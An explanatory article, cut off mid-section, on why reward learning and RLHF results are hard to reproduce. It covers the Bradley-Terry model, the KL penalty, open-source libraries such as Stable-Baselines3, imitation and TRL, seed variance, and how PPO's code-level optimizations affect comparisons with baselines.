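# Open-source reference implementations and the reproducibility of reward learning research

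## What is reward learning, and when does a result in it count as reproduced?

Reward learning is a family of machine learning methods in which a system infers what it should optimise from human demonstrations, comparisons or other feedback, instead of following a reward that a programmer wrote by hand. It grew out of reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. That works well when somebody can write the reward down, as in a game with a score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg, where it is unclear how to write the reward as a function of the robot's sensor readings. A rough approximation often leads to behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Reward learning later helped turn raw language models into chat assistants.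 Most people who study it build on a handful of shared code libraries, so whether their findings hold up depends partly on that code.

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) is a set of small diagnostic tasks for reward learning code. In one task, an agent can walk to a goal in two steps, for a reward of 1, or try a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and otherwise to a trap with a reward of −100. One attempt from start to finish is an episode, and a recorded episode is a rollout. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. The policy is the rule that picks the next action, in practice usually a neural network. If the episode stops at the goal or the trap, a policy that always walks earns a return of 1, and a policy that always takes the shortcut averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−100) = −49.5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase its average return.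 In reward learning, the agent faces the same problem but isn't given the reward values.

### Learning from demonstrations

One way to fill the gap is to have an expert demonstrate the task. Imitation learning methods learn a policy from these demonstrations. The simplest, behavioural cloning, fits the policy directly to the expert's recorded choices, as one would fit any classifier. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour, then trains a policy on that reward.

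A classifier can also supply the reward. The best-known example is GAIL, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016). GAIL trains two networks in alternation, a policy and a discriminator. The discriminator takes a state and an action and outputs the probability that they came from the expert rather than the learner. (Ho and Ermon's own formulas reverse the labels and treat the logarithm of the output as a cost.) In each cycle, the current policy generates new rollouts, and the discriminator takes a training step on those rollouts and the demonstrations. The policy then takes a reinforcement learning step, with higher rewards for actions that the discriminator rates as more likely to be the expert's. Once the learner behaves exactly like the expert, the discriminator can do no better than output one half everywhere. The reward changes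 as the discriminator trains, and Kostrikov and colleagues caution in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) that it may not correspond to any true reward. A related method, AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning), changes the form of the discriminator with the aim of recovering a reusable reward.

### Learning from comparisons

Some behaviour, such as a backflip by a many-jointed robot, is hard to demonstrate but easy for most people to recognise when done well. Christiano and colleagues therefore showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which clip was better. Each judgement took three to five seconds on average, and each experiment with human feedback needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

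The usual way to get from "A is better than B" to a number is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a score r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

For video clips, r is the predicted reward summed over the clip. For a language model, it is a single score for the whole response. If two options have equal scores, each has a probability of one half of being chosen. A reward model is a network trained to produce these scores. Its loss on each comparison is −log P, where P is the probability it assigned to the option the human chose.

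Suppose the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1. Then P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 0.73. If the human chose A, the loss is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31, and training widens the gap a little. If the human chose B, the loss is −log 0.27 ≈ 1.31, and training moves the scores further in the other direction.

Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same losses. In statistical terms, comparisons identify only differences in reward (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The formula therefore doesn't set a zero point, and someone has to choose one before reinforcement learning starts. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to zero mean and constant spread. They also assumed that a human answers at random 10% of the time, which changes the 0.73 above to 0.71. Choices like these are implementation details, which have to be specified in the code but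 which the description of the algorithm omits or mentions only in passing.

### RLHF and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same idea to language models. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI gave what became its standard outline in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes the InstructGPT models:

1. People write good answers to prompts, and the developers fine-tune a pretrained language model to imitate them. OpenAI's training set for this step had about 13,000 prompts.
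2. People compare the model's answers, and the developers fit a reward model to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. OpenAI's labelers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, on about 33,000 prompts; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.
3. The developers train the language model, now the policy, to score well on the reward model. OpenAI used the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) and about 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

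In the third step, each episode has a single action. The prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the episode ends once the reward model scores the response. Developers can repeat the last two steps with fresh comparisons of the new policy's responses.

The reward model is only an approximation, and a policy that optimises it too hard drifts into text that scores well and reads badly. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that shares its title with the survey by Liu and colleagues, names repeated text and sudden changes of language among the symptoms of such excess. The common remedy is the KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model from the first step. For a prompt x and a response y, the policy then maximises

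r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where π(y|x) is the probability of the response under the policy in training, π_ref(y|x) is its probability under the reference policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a response four times as likely as it was, the logarithm is about 1.39, and with β = 0.1 the response loses 0.14 points of reward. A response that has become less likely gains a little. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, which is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. As of 2026, according to Lambert, most RLHF implementations use this penalty.

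This outline omits some details. For example, the objective for OpenAI's InstructGPT models had another term, which rewarded the policy for still predicting ordinary pretraining text well. OpenAI added it because performance on public language benchmarks had dropped.

### Reference implementations, baselines and seeds

A reference implementation is public code that other researchers treat as the standard version of an algorithm. The one for Ho and Ermon's method came out with their paper. Others are part of a library, a maintained package of code that other people can build on. For example, the *imitation* library (Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2022) contains seven imitation and reward learning algorithms with a shared interface.

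Gleave and colleagues say that a key use of their open-source library is to supply baselines, the existing methods that a new method is compared against in an experiment. A claimed improvement is the difference between the two methods' results, and the people who propose the new method commonly produce both. If they implement the baseline poorly, the new method looks better than it is. Gleave and colleagues warn that this can lead to spurious positive results, since small implementation details can change performance considerably.

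Chance also affects the result. A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, such as the starting weights of a network. Comparing runs that differ only in seed shows how much of a result is due to chance. Gleave and colleagues ran each algorithm with five seeds and reported, for GAIL on a simulated four-legged robot, a mean return of 2126 with a 95% interval of ±119, compared with 2408 for the expert. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning*, a 2022 review, notes that even the same seed can give different results on different platforms.

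### Four meanings of "reproduced"

Suppose a paper reports that new method A earns a return of 900 and baseline B earns 800. Calling this result reproducible could mean any of four different things.

The weakest form of reproduction is a rerun, in which another team runs the original code and gets 900 and 800 again. This confirms that the paper reports what the code does, but not that the code is correct, because the rerun repeats any bugs. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about errors in shared data.

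An independent reproduction is a stricter test, in which the team writes new code from the paper's description and must still get about 900 for A. Often the description isn't detailed enough. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2019 study by Raff of 255 manuscripts, with an overall success rate of 63.5%. The rate was 85% where the original authors helped and 4% where they did not reply. Authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to help, so this very large gap probably overstates how much the help mattered.

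A result can also hold across new seeds and new tasks. For example, A might keep earning about 900 over twenty further runs and do well on robots that weren't tested in the paper. Neither a rerun nor an independent reproduction shows this if the team copies the original tasks and runs each once.

Finally, a conclusion can be reproduced on a different codebase, meaning that A still beats B when somebody builds both on different code, even if the returns change. If the new code gives 600 for A and 500 for B, the conclusion holds although the numbers have not been reproduced. If it gives 900 for A and 950 for B, the team has reproduced the headline number but not the conclusion. This last sense matters most to anyone choosing between methods, and a successful rerun is weak evidence for it.

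Official definitions differ from these and from each other. In *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), the computing society ACM announced that it was swapping its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated", so a "reproduced" badge on a 2019 paper means the same as a "replicated" badge on a 2021 paper, and vice versa. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) distinguishes the two terms by whether the data are new and has no separate term for new code.

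| What the second team does | ACM, since 2020 | National Academies | Pineau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the original code and data | reproduced | reproducibility | reproducible |
| Writes new code, keeps the data | replicated | no separate term | robust |
| Gathers new data, uses similar methods | no separate term | replicability | replicable |

These schemes fit reinforcement learning awkwardly because an agent generates its own data by acting, so a new seed already means new data. None of them has a term for two methods keeping the same ranking when the code changes. The closest is "interpretation reproducibility", which Semmelrock and colleagues take from Gundersen. It allows the outcome and even the analysis to differ, as long as the interpretation stays the same.

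### Why reward learning is harder to reproduce

Results in ordinary reinforcement learning already depend on lucky seeds and undocumented details. Reward learning adds a second learner, and each learner affects the other's training. In the method of Christiano and colleagues, the reward model trains on clips of the policy's behaviour, while the policy trains on the reward model's predictions. Freire and colleagues describe how this can go wrong. Midway through training, the policy reaches a very good state that the reward model has never seen. The reward model's prediction for that state is arbitrary and probably lower than for some familiar, middling state. Training then steers the policy away from the good state, no clips of it reach the human, and the reward model's error persists. Whether this happens in a given run depends partly on chance, which would explain why Freire and colleagues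 saw results vary so much from seed to seed.

They tested the explanation by making the policy act at random 10% of the time while it collected clips for comparison. Of the three fixes they tried, this gave the most stable results, with returns similar to or well above the original's. That supports their explanation, at least on small diagnostic tasks.

Having two learners also makes failure hard to trace. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) observes that when a policy trained on a learned reward does badly, it is often unclear whether the reward was wrong or the reinforcement learning fell short. Success is ambiguous too, because many different rewards can produce the desired rollouts in one environment, and *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) points out that only a small subset of them match what the user wants. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*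 (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) found learned rewards that could not train a new policy from scratch. The usual test can miss this failure because it evaluates only the policy trained alongside the reward. Someone could therefore reproduce the reported return without having a reward that is useful for anything else.

An outside team without OpenAI's data also has to collect its own prompts and feedback. OpenAI's prompts came mainly from its own customers, and about 40 contractors supplied the demonstrations and comparisons. Its training labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a second set of similar labelers would contradict roughly one in four of the original judgements. The new reward model would therefore differ even if the code were identical.

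Many researchers avoid the expense by simulating the human. Christiano and colleagues ran some of their experiments with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, and Freire and colleagues also took their comparisons from the true reward. Anyone can repeat such an experiment exactly. But this kind of simulated judge makes no mistakes, so a result that reproduces with it may not carry over to people.

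In a simulated robot task or a video game, experimenters can hide the true reward from the learner and later use it to measure the return. When Christiano and colleagues turned to tasks with no written reward, such as the backflip, they had to rely on human judgement and published videos. Language models nearly always lack a written reward too, at least for qualities such as helpfulness. OpenAI's main measure for InstructGPT was how often labelers preferred its answers. A measure that is easier to compute is a reward model's accuracy, the share of unseen comparisons in which it gives the human's choice the higher score; Lambert calls this "a proxy for a proxy". If two teams follow the same recipe and get models that behave differently, they have no true return with which to check who got it right. They need new judgements, from people or from another model, and the result then also depends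 on how they collect those judgements.

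## Which shared libraries does the field use, and how did they become its baselines?

Researchers who test reward learning on simulated robots and video games mostly use different libraries from researchers who train language models. In both areas, OpenAI released much of the early public code but later stopped developing it, and other groups' libraries replaced it.

### From OpenAI Baselines to Stable-Baselines3

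Ho and Ermon's code for *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL) dates from early 2016. They built it on Theano, a neural network framework that has since fallen out of use, and designed it to run on a cluster. *OpenAI's Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Code* (2017), a blog post on how to run it on a single machine, calls the code "quite robust" but short on documentation. Users were posting variants of "please help me run the code!!" on the code's issues page. OpenAI has since archived the code and expects no further updates. Justin Fu released the code for AIRL in 2018, and other researchers built directly on it. For example, the GitHub code for *Adversarial Imitation Via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from the same year, adapts Fu's.

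Code like this supports one paper, but OpenAI Baselines, which OpenAI (2017) launched that May, had a broader purpose. It came out of an internal effort to reproduce published reinforcement learning algorithms, and OpenAI wanted to make sure that apparent advances were never due to comparison with "buggy or untuned versions of existing algorithms". Of ten popular reimplementations that its staff looked at, six had subtle bugs that a community member had found and the code's author had confirmed. The worst of these inflated the reported scores.

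OpenAI also showed how a careful programmer can introduce a bug by following a paper. In its paper on DQN, an algorithm that learned to play Atari games, DeepMind mentions clipping "the error term from the update" to between −1 and 1. This means clipping the error where it enters the gradient, so that a large error still changes the network, but only by a limited amount. A programmer might instead clip the loss, which makes it flat wherever the error is large. The gradient there is zero, so the network learns nothing from its largest errors. OpenAI found that one public implementation clipped the loss and performed worse as a result.

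OpenAI's Baselines library started with DQN and three variants and later added GAIL, along with PPO and several other reinforcement learning algorithms. According to Ecosyste.ms' May 2025 catalogue entry, *openai/baselines*, OpenAI had put the library in maintenance mode, promising only bug fixes and minor updates. The last recorded change was in August 2024, and the main version still required TensorFlow 1, which Google had long since replaced.

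By then most development had moved elsewhere. In 2018 Ashley Hill, Antonin Raffin and others forked OpenAI Baselines, copying the code to develop it separately, and called their version Stable Baselines. They kept GAIL, and the documentation credits OpenAI's original GAIL code. Stable Baselines is now in maintenance mode too, and its page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, directs users to its successor.

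That successor is a complete rewrite in PyTorch, the framework most users preferred in a survey. Raffin, Hill and colleagues (2021), in *Stable-Baselines3*, justify it much as OpenAI had justified its own library four years earlier. They checked each algorithm against earlier implementations, and their automated tests cover 95% of the code. They list three legacies of OpenAI Baselines: the layout of the code, the tools for handling environments, and the "code-level optimizations", small tricks that affect how well an algorithm learns.

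In Stable-Baselines3's *Migrating from Stable-Baselines*, the maintainers say they dropped GAIL to focus on model-free reinforcement learning, and they point users to the *imitation* library instead. They also removed the function for behavioural cloning. Gleave and colleagues describe the decision as dropping imitation algorithms in favour of their own library's versions. Adam Gleave and Maximilian Ernestus co-wrote both libraries' papers, so this was hardly an independent endorsement. Still, users of the most prominent successor to OpenAI Baselines who wanted to run GAIL were now sent to one particular implementation.

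### The *imitation* library

The *imitation* library comes from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. (OpenAI's archived GAIL repository, also named imitation, is a separate project.) According to imitation's *Release Notes*, the initial release in May 2020 contained prototypes of four algorithms. The developers moved the library to PyTorch in 2021 and added preference learning in July 2022.

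By the time of their 2022 paper, Gleave and colleagues had the following seven algorithms:

- behavioural cloning;
- DAgger, in which the learner acts and an expert supplies the action it should have taken;
- GAIL;
- AIRL;
- maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an older method for problems small enough to list every state in a table;
- a simple baseline that estimates the density of the expert's behaviour and uses it as a reward;
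- the method of Christiano and colleagues for learning from comparisons.

The shared interface lets a researcher run several algorithms on the same task without learning several codebases. Some comparisons are also fairer because GAIL and AIRL use the same training code and differ only in the discriminator, so a difference between their results is unlikely to come from something like how one programmer collected rollouts. Users can also pair the imitation algorithms with any of the seven reinforcement learning algorithms in Stable-Baselines3. Earlier implementations often built the imitation method into one reinforcement learning algorithm, so switching to another meant rewriting much of the code. The GAIL paper's code, for example, supported only TRPO, a predecessor of PPO.

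To guard against the weak baselines they warn of, Gleave and colleagues wrote automated tests that execute 98% of the code. The tests catch crashes and many plain errors, but they can't establish that an algorithm learns as well as it should, because code with a poorly chosen learning rate, for instance, passes every test. Gleave and colleagues therefore also benchmarked the algorithms on tasks from earlier papers, where most came close to the expert's return.

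They also compared their library with the alternatives, including Coach, a general reinforcement learning library from Intel. These are some of their figures from 2022:

| Code | Imitation and reward learning algorithms | Time since last change | Changes approved in six months | Test coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *imitation* | 7 | under a week | 103 | 98% |
| APReL | 1 | under a month | 0 | none |
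| Intel Coach | 2 | a month | 7 | over 58% |
| Stable Baselines 2 | 1 | over 3 months | 1 | 89% |
| OpenAI Baselines | 1 | over 2.5 years | 0 | 49% |
| GAIL paper's code | 2 | over 4 years | 0 | none |
| AIRL paper's code | 4 | over 4 years | 0 | none |

The winning library's developers chose the measures, which concern maintenance and engineering. A researcher could still get a correct result from Fu's untested code or a wrong one from a library with 98% test coverage. The comparison does show that by 2022 the original code for the two best-known adversarial methods had not been updated for more than four years. Anyone who wanted to use it had to get obsolete frameworks working first.

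Development of the *imitation* library, by Gleave and colleagues, has since slowed as well. Its first stable release, in October 2023, added an eighth algorithm and tuned settings for common combinations of algorithm and task. The latest release listed in September 2025 came out that January and, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of imitation*, fixed a bug that affected computers with more than one processing device. As of late August 2025, the maintainers had merged none of the three changes proposed in the preceding year, and 95 issues were open. In 2022 they had approved 103 changes in six months. On the measures of activity in the table, the library now resembled the software it had replaced, though it still had about 3,900 downloads a month.

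### Libraries for preference queries

Before the *imitation* library offered public code for learning from comparisons, Matthew Rahtz had released a reproduction of the method of Christiano and colleagues. In spring 2020, Cody Wild reworked Rahtz's code for the Berkeley centre so that researchers could plug it into other experiments. The reproduction leaves out several features of the original, including the assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time. Researchers who used it as their baseline were therefore comparing against a simplified version of the method, although Rahtz's documentation lists the changes.

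APReL, from Stanford University, deals with the narrower problem of choosing which questions to ask. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) point out that a single comparison provides at most one bit of information, so a robot that asks badly chosen questions wastes its user's time. Their library assumes that somebody has already picked the relevant features of a trajectory, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and only the weights are unknown. The library maintains a probability distribution over the weights, updates it with Bayes' rule after each answer, and then searches for the next question.

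The library offers five published methods for choosing which questions to ask the user. One of them, volume removal, favours questions whose answer the current distribution cannot predict. A question comparing two nearly identical trajectories meets this criterion perfectly, even though the user can't tell them apart. A later method, which maximises the mutual information between the answer and the reward, avoids this problem by favouring questions that are both informative and easy for the user to answer. Because the library includes both methods, researchers can easily compare them with everything else held fixed.

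Gleave and colleagues call APReL complementary to their own library, which handles rewards represented by large neural networks. APReL seems to have been lightly maintained. Code Maven's *Stanford-ILIAD*, a listing of the Stanford group's code from about late 2024, dates APReL's last change to December 2023.

### Language models

OpenAI also released early RLHF code, lm-human-preferences, for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which applied reward learning to language models three years before InstructGPT. OpenAI has since archived that code too. According to the notice reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *lm-human-preferences*, the company moved the accompanying files from one cloud provider to another, and the code "may no longer work".

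TRL, from the AI company Hugging Face, is the library with the best-documented reach today. Its first commit is more than six years old, so it began not long after OpenAI's release. Hugging Face's announcement *TRL v1.0* (March 31, 2026) describes how TRL grew from a research codebase into software that production systems depend on. TRL now implements more than 75 methods for training a language model after pretraining, and the developers want these to be easy to "try, compare, and actually use in practice". By late August 2026 it had reached version 1.11.0, and PyPI's *TRL* page listed newly stabilised features, so it was under active development.

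Hugging Face counts 3 million downloads of TRL a month and more than 130,000 public models trained with it. The download figure is over 700 times the one for *imitation* in 2025. Automated systems often download packages repeatedly, so downloads don't measure the number of users, but the gap is so large that most of the activity is almost certainly in TRL. Two other popular training tools, Unsloth and Axolotl, are built directly on TRL, so choices in its code can also affect people who don't think of themselves as TRL users.

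TRL has several alternatives. CarperAI, an open research group, released trlX in 2022 for RLHF on larger models. OpenRLHF and verl (originally from ByteDance) spread reinforcement learning across many processors. The Allen Institute for AI develops Open Instruct and uses it to train its openly released models.

### How a library selects baselines

A library can determine which methods the field compares against, though none of these developers intended that. This can happen in three steps, and the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

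A library starts to become a baseline when it saves researchers work. To use GAIL as a baseline in 2017, a researcher had to install Theano and work out largely undocumented code, or else write a new version. In the command-line examples for the library by Gleave and colleagues, switching from GAIL to AIRL means changing one word. OpenAI launched Baselines with a similar aim, to let researchers spend less time reimplementing old algorithms. Researchers did adopt such libraries. Raffin and colleagues reported more than 200 citations for Stable Baselines, and the maintainers' blog post *Stable-Baselines3* put the number above 300.

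These figures don't measure how many of the papers used the library for a baseline. Some people use such libraries simply to train an agent, as in the projects Raffin and colleagues mention on attacking WiFi networks and damping vibrations in bridges. We can therefore only infer, though fairly safely, that researchers prefer baselines that are easy to run. Being in a library can make a method popular, but developers also choose methods that are popular already. Raffin and colleagues describe the seven algorithms they included as "commonly used as experimental baselines".

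Methods outside the library then appear less often in comparison tables. The maintainers of Stable-Baselines3 dropped two older reinforcement learning algorithms, ACER and ACKTR, because they were complex and simpler alternatives performed as well. Anyone who wanted to compare against them afterwards had to get TensorFlow 1 code running again or find another version. This probably made the two algorithms rarer in papers, but the maintainers' decision is not evidence that it did, because researchers might have abandoned them anyway if the simpler algorithms were as good.

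Comparing GAIL with ACER and ACKTR could separate the two explanations. Stable-Baselines3 also dropped GAIL, but for reasons of scope rather than performance, and users could still get it from *imitation*. If availability matters, GAIL should have remained a baseline in imitation learning papers more often than ACER and ACKTR did in reinforcement learning papers. Someone could check this by counting the baselines in papers from before and after the change, but without such a count, this is the weakest step in the argument.

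For language models, a method's prominence in a library may matter more than its inclusion, since inclusion alone doesn't make a method stand out in a library of more than 75. The overview on TRL's PyPI page names only supervised fine-tuning, DPO (direct preference optimization, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization, a relative of PPO that scores each answer against others to the same prompt).

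Finally, the results reported for a baseline often reflect a library's default settings. Users set an algorithm's hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, before training. Libraries supply default values, and researchers running an unfamiliar baseline have little incentive to change them. In Stable-Baselines3, the defaults for PPO suit continuous control tasks such as simulated robots. The maintainers recommend different settings for Atari games, and a researcher who misses that advice will test PPO on Atari with settings meant for continuous control. The defaults for DDPG, an older algorithm for continuous control, are those of its successor, TD3, so results reported as "DDPG" with default settings come from a hybrid that was not tested in the original DDPG paper.

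Defaults also change between versions. PPO has an optional step called value clipping, which limits how much one of its networks can change in a single update. Setting the relevant option to "None" left value clipping on in Stable Baselines but turns it off in Stable-Baselines3, where "None" is the default. The maintainers documented the change, which they made to bring PPO closer to its original implementation, but two papers that both used "PPO with default settings" could have run different algorithms.

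The clearest evidence that such a setting can matter comes from the rewrite. While checking A2C, a simpler relative of PPO, the maintainers trained it twice with the same code and hardware. The runs differed only in a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, 0.00001 in one and 0.0000001 in the other, yet their learning curves were very different. The maintainers also found that PyTorch's version of the optimiser, the routine that updates the network's weights, behaves differently from TensorFlow's and can make training less stable. Stable-Baselines3 includes a substitute that matches TensorFlow's behaviour, but users have to select it. It is unknown how many do, because neither Raffin and colleagues nor Gleave and colleagues report how often researchers change the defaults.

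## What did deep reinforcement learning research find when it compared implementations?

Most reward learning methods train the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Ho and Ermon's GAIL code used TRPO (trust region policy optimization), and OpenAI used PPO for InstructGPT. If the code for one of these algorithms is weak, the reward learning results that depend on it get worse too. Between 2017 and 2020, several groups compared implementations on tasks with hand-written rewards and found that the same algorithm could perform very differently depending on whose code they ran. A larger comparison in 2025 found that this was still true of popular libraries.

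TRPO and PPO both collect rollouts with the current policy and raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. They also limit how far the policy can move in one update, because rollouts from the old policy give poor estimates for a very different new one. TRPO caps the KL divergence between the old and new policies. PPO uses a simpler rule called clipping, under which raising a good action's probability stops improving the objective once the ratio of its new probability to its old one passes a limit such as 1.2.

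### One algorithm, three codebases

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, asked whether commonly used baseline implementations were comparable. They took three public versions of TRPO: the code from its inventors, the version in a research library called rllab, and the version in OpenAI Baselines. With each, they trained policies for two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. The policy network had two layers of 64 units. Each result is the average return of five runs with different seeds, with its standard error:

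| TRPO code | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1939 ± 140 | 2674 ± 227 |
| rllab | 834 ± 317 | 1303 ± 89 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 205 ± 256 | 2828 ± 70 |

On HalfCheetah, the original code achieved a return more than nine times as high as OpenAI's. On Hopper, OpenAI's was slightly ahead, so neither codebase was the better choice for both tasks. Three versions of DDPG also differed, with HalfCheetah returns of 4198, 2771 and 1573.

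Differences this large can determine how good a new method looks. With the same network size, OpenAI's PPO earned 2201 ± 323 on HalfCheetah. PPO's gain would be almost 2000 points with OpenAI's TRPO as the baseline, but 262 with the original TRPO code, which is less than PPO's standard error.

The comparison was not perfectly controlled. Henderson and colleagues say in their supplement that they used batches of 20,000 samples for the original and rllab code, but 5,000 for OpenAI's. The rllab version also estimated future returns with a linear function because it had no neural network for this. Some of the gap therefore comes from settings that anyone could have seen and reported. The figure of 205 may also be unusually low, because TRPO averaged about 1255 on HalfCheetah in a separate experiment in the same paper, apparently with the same OpenAI code.

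### How much of the difference is luck?

Henderson and colleagues also ran TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the seed, and split the runs at random into two groups of five. The average learning curves of the two groups differed significantly (p = 0.0016). *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, reports the same figures. It found no significant difference in the same test on Hopper (p = 0.18).

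In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) measured how often statistical tests find a difference between two groups of runs of the same algorithm. In their first example, they compared OpenAI's DDPG with itself, using five seeds on each side, and got a "significant" difference (p = 0.031). They then repeatedly drew pairs of groups from 42 runs of one algorithm. With five runs per group and an expected false alarm rate of 5%, the actual rate was about 10% for the bootstrap (resampling the observed runs) and slightly more than 5% for Welch's t-test.

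With few seeds, the bigger risk was missing a real difference. Colas and colleagues calculated that comparing two variants of DDPG on HalfCheetah with five seeds each would miss a true gap of 1382 points 51% of the time, even though the gap was 39% of the weaker variant's return. Ten seeds each would cut the risk to 19%. Most of the papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five runs or fewer, and some reported only the best two or three.

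Results from recent code still depend partly on chance. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran PPO 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks, using an implementation based on the CleanRL library. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, 30% of the runs failed. With only five runs each, two labs using identical code could reach opposite conclusions about PPO's reliability on this task, because each would have a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of seeing no failures and a 16% chance of seeing at least three.

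Seeds also complicate the study of small code changes. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment-Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites evidence that changing a single bit can alter a run as much as changing the seed. This weakens the A2C example from the Stable-Baselines3 rewrite, in which two runs with slightly different constants had very different learning curves. Attributing that difference to the constant would require many runs with each value.

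### What made PPO better than TRPO?

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, used enough runs to separate the effect of an algorithm from that of its code. Researchers generally credited PPO's advantage over TRPO to clipping. But when Engstrom and colleagues read the PPO code in OpenAI Baselines, they found nine "code-level optimizations" that the paper on PPO barely described or left out:

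1. Value clipping limits how far the estimates of future return can move in one update.
2. Reward scaling divides the rewards by a running measure of their spread.
3. Orthogonal initialisation sets the networks' starting weights in a particular way, with a different scale for each layer.
4. Learning rate annealing shrinks the update steps as training goes on (for some tasks only).
5. Reward clipping cuts off rewards outside a range, usually −5 to 5 or −10 to 10.
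6. Observation normalisation rescales the robot's sensor readings to mean zero and variance one.
7. Observation clipping cuts off extreme readings.
8. The networks use the hyperbolic tangent function between layers.
9. Gradient clipping shrinks any update whose overall size exceeds a limit.

Value clipping acts on the value network, which PPO trains alongside the policy to estimate the return it can expect from each state. The paper on PPO describes minimising the squared difference between the estimate V and a target. OpenAI's code minimises a different quantity:

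max[(V − target)², (clip(V, V_old − ε, V_old + ε) − target)²].

Here V_old is the estimate before the update, and ε is the same number that PPO uses to clip probability ratios. Suppose ε is 0.2, the old estimate was 10, the target is 12 and the new estimate is 11. The ordinary loss is (11 − 12)² = 1. Clipping limits the new estimate to 10.2, which gives a loss of (10.2 − 12)² = 3.24, and the code uses the larger loss. A small change in V doesn't affect the clipped loss, so the gradient is zero and this example no longer moves the estimate towards the target. The effect of value clipping also depends on the scale of the rewards, because a change of 0.2 is large when returns are around 1 but tiny when they are in the thousands.

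Reward scaling uses a running sum of rewards, R_t = γR_{t−1} + r_t, where r_t is the latest reward and γ is a discount factor such as 0.99. At each step, the code updates this sum and divides the latest reward by the standard deviation of all the sums so far. If the standard deviation is 50, a reward of 5 becomes 0.1. Because the standard deviation changes during training, the same action in the same state can earn different rewards at different points in training.

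To find out how much the nine optimizations contributed, Engstrom and colleagues built the two missing combinations, PPO without them and TRPO with them. They trained at least 80 agents for each average return:

| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the optimizations | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the optimizations | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
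| TRPO without them | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |

On Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, PPO as released scores 3292 and plain TRPO scores 2791. A conventional comparison would report a gain of 501, which combines the effects of changing the algorithm and adding the optimizations. Switching the algorithm alone changes the score by at most 242 (3292 − 3050), while adding the optimizations alone changes it by at most 557 (3292 − 2735).

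The optimizations account for more than half of the gain of 501 whichever change comes first, but their exact share depends on the order. Adding the optimizations to plain TRPO raises the return by 259, and then switching to PPO adds 242. Switching to PPO first lowers the return by 56, and then adding the optimizations raises it by 557.

On Humanoid the ranking reverses, and TRPO with the optimizations beats PPO by 224 points. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of optimizations for TRPO but copied OpenAI's for PPO, so the extra tuning may explain part of TRPO's lead.

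They also tried PPO without clipping probability ratios, again with a tuned set of optimizations. It did about as well as standard PPO on Humanoid and slightly worse on Hopper, but on Walker2d it earned 2867, compared with 3292 for standard PPO. So their conclusion that high performance doesn't require clipping fits Humanoid better than Walker2d.

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, built over 50 design choices into a single codebase and trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. Giving the policy network's last layer smaller starting weights improved performance on Humanoid by 66%, although researchers rarely report how they initialise the policy. Observation normalisation was crucial on every robot but Hopper. Value clipping, one of the "optimizations" in OpenAI's code, made performance worse at every threshold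 tested.

The choice of algorithm also mattered. When the rest of the code was shared, PPO's objective did better than the alternatives on four of the five robots and was among the best on the fifth. TRPO was not one of the alternatives, so this doesn't contradict Engstrom and colleagues, but it counts against reading their result as evidence that algorithms hardly matter.

### Do popular libraries still disagree?

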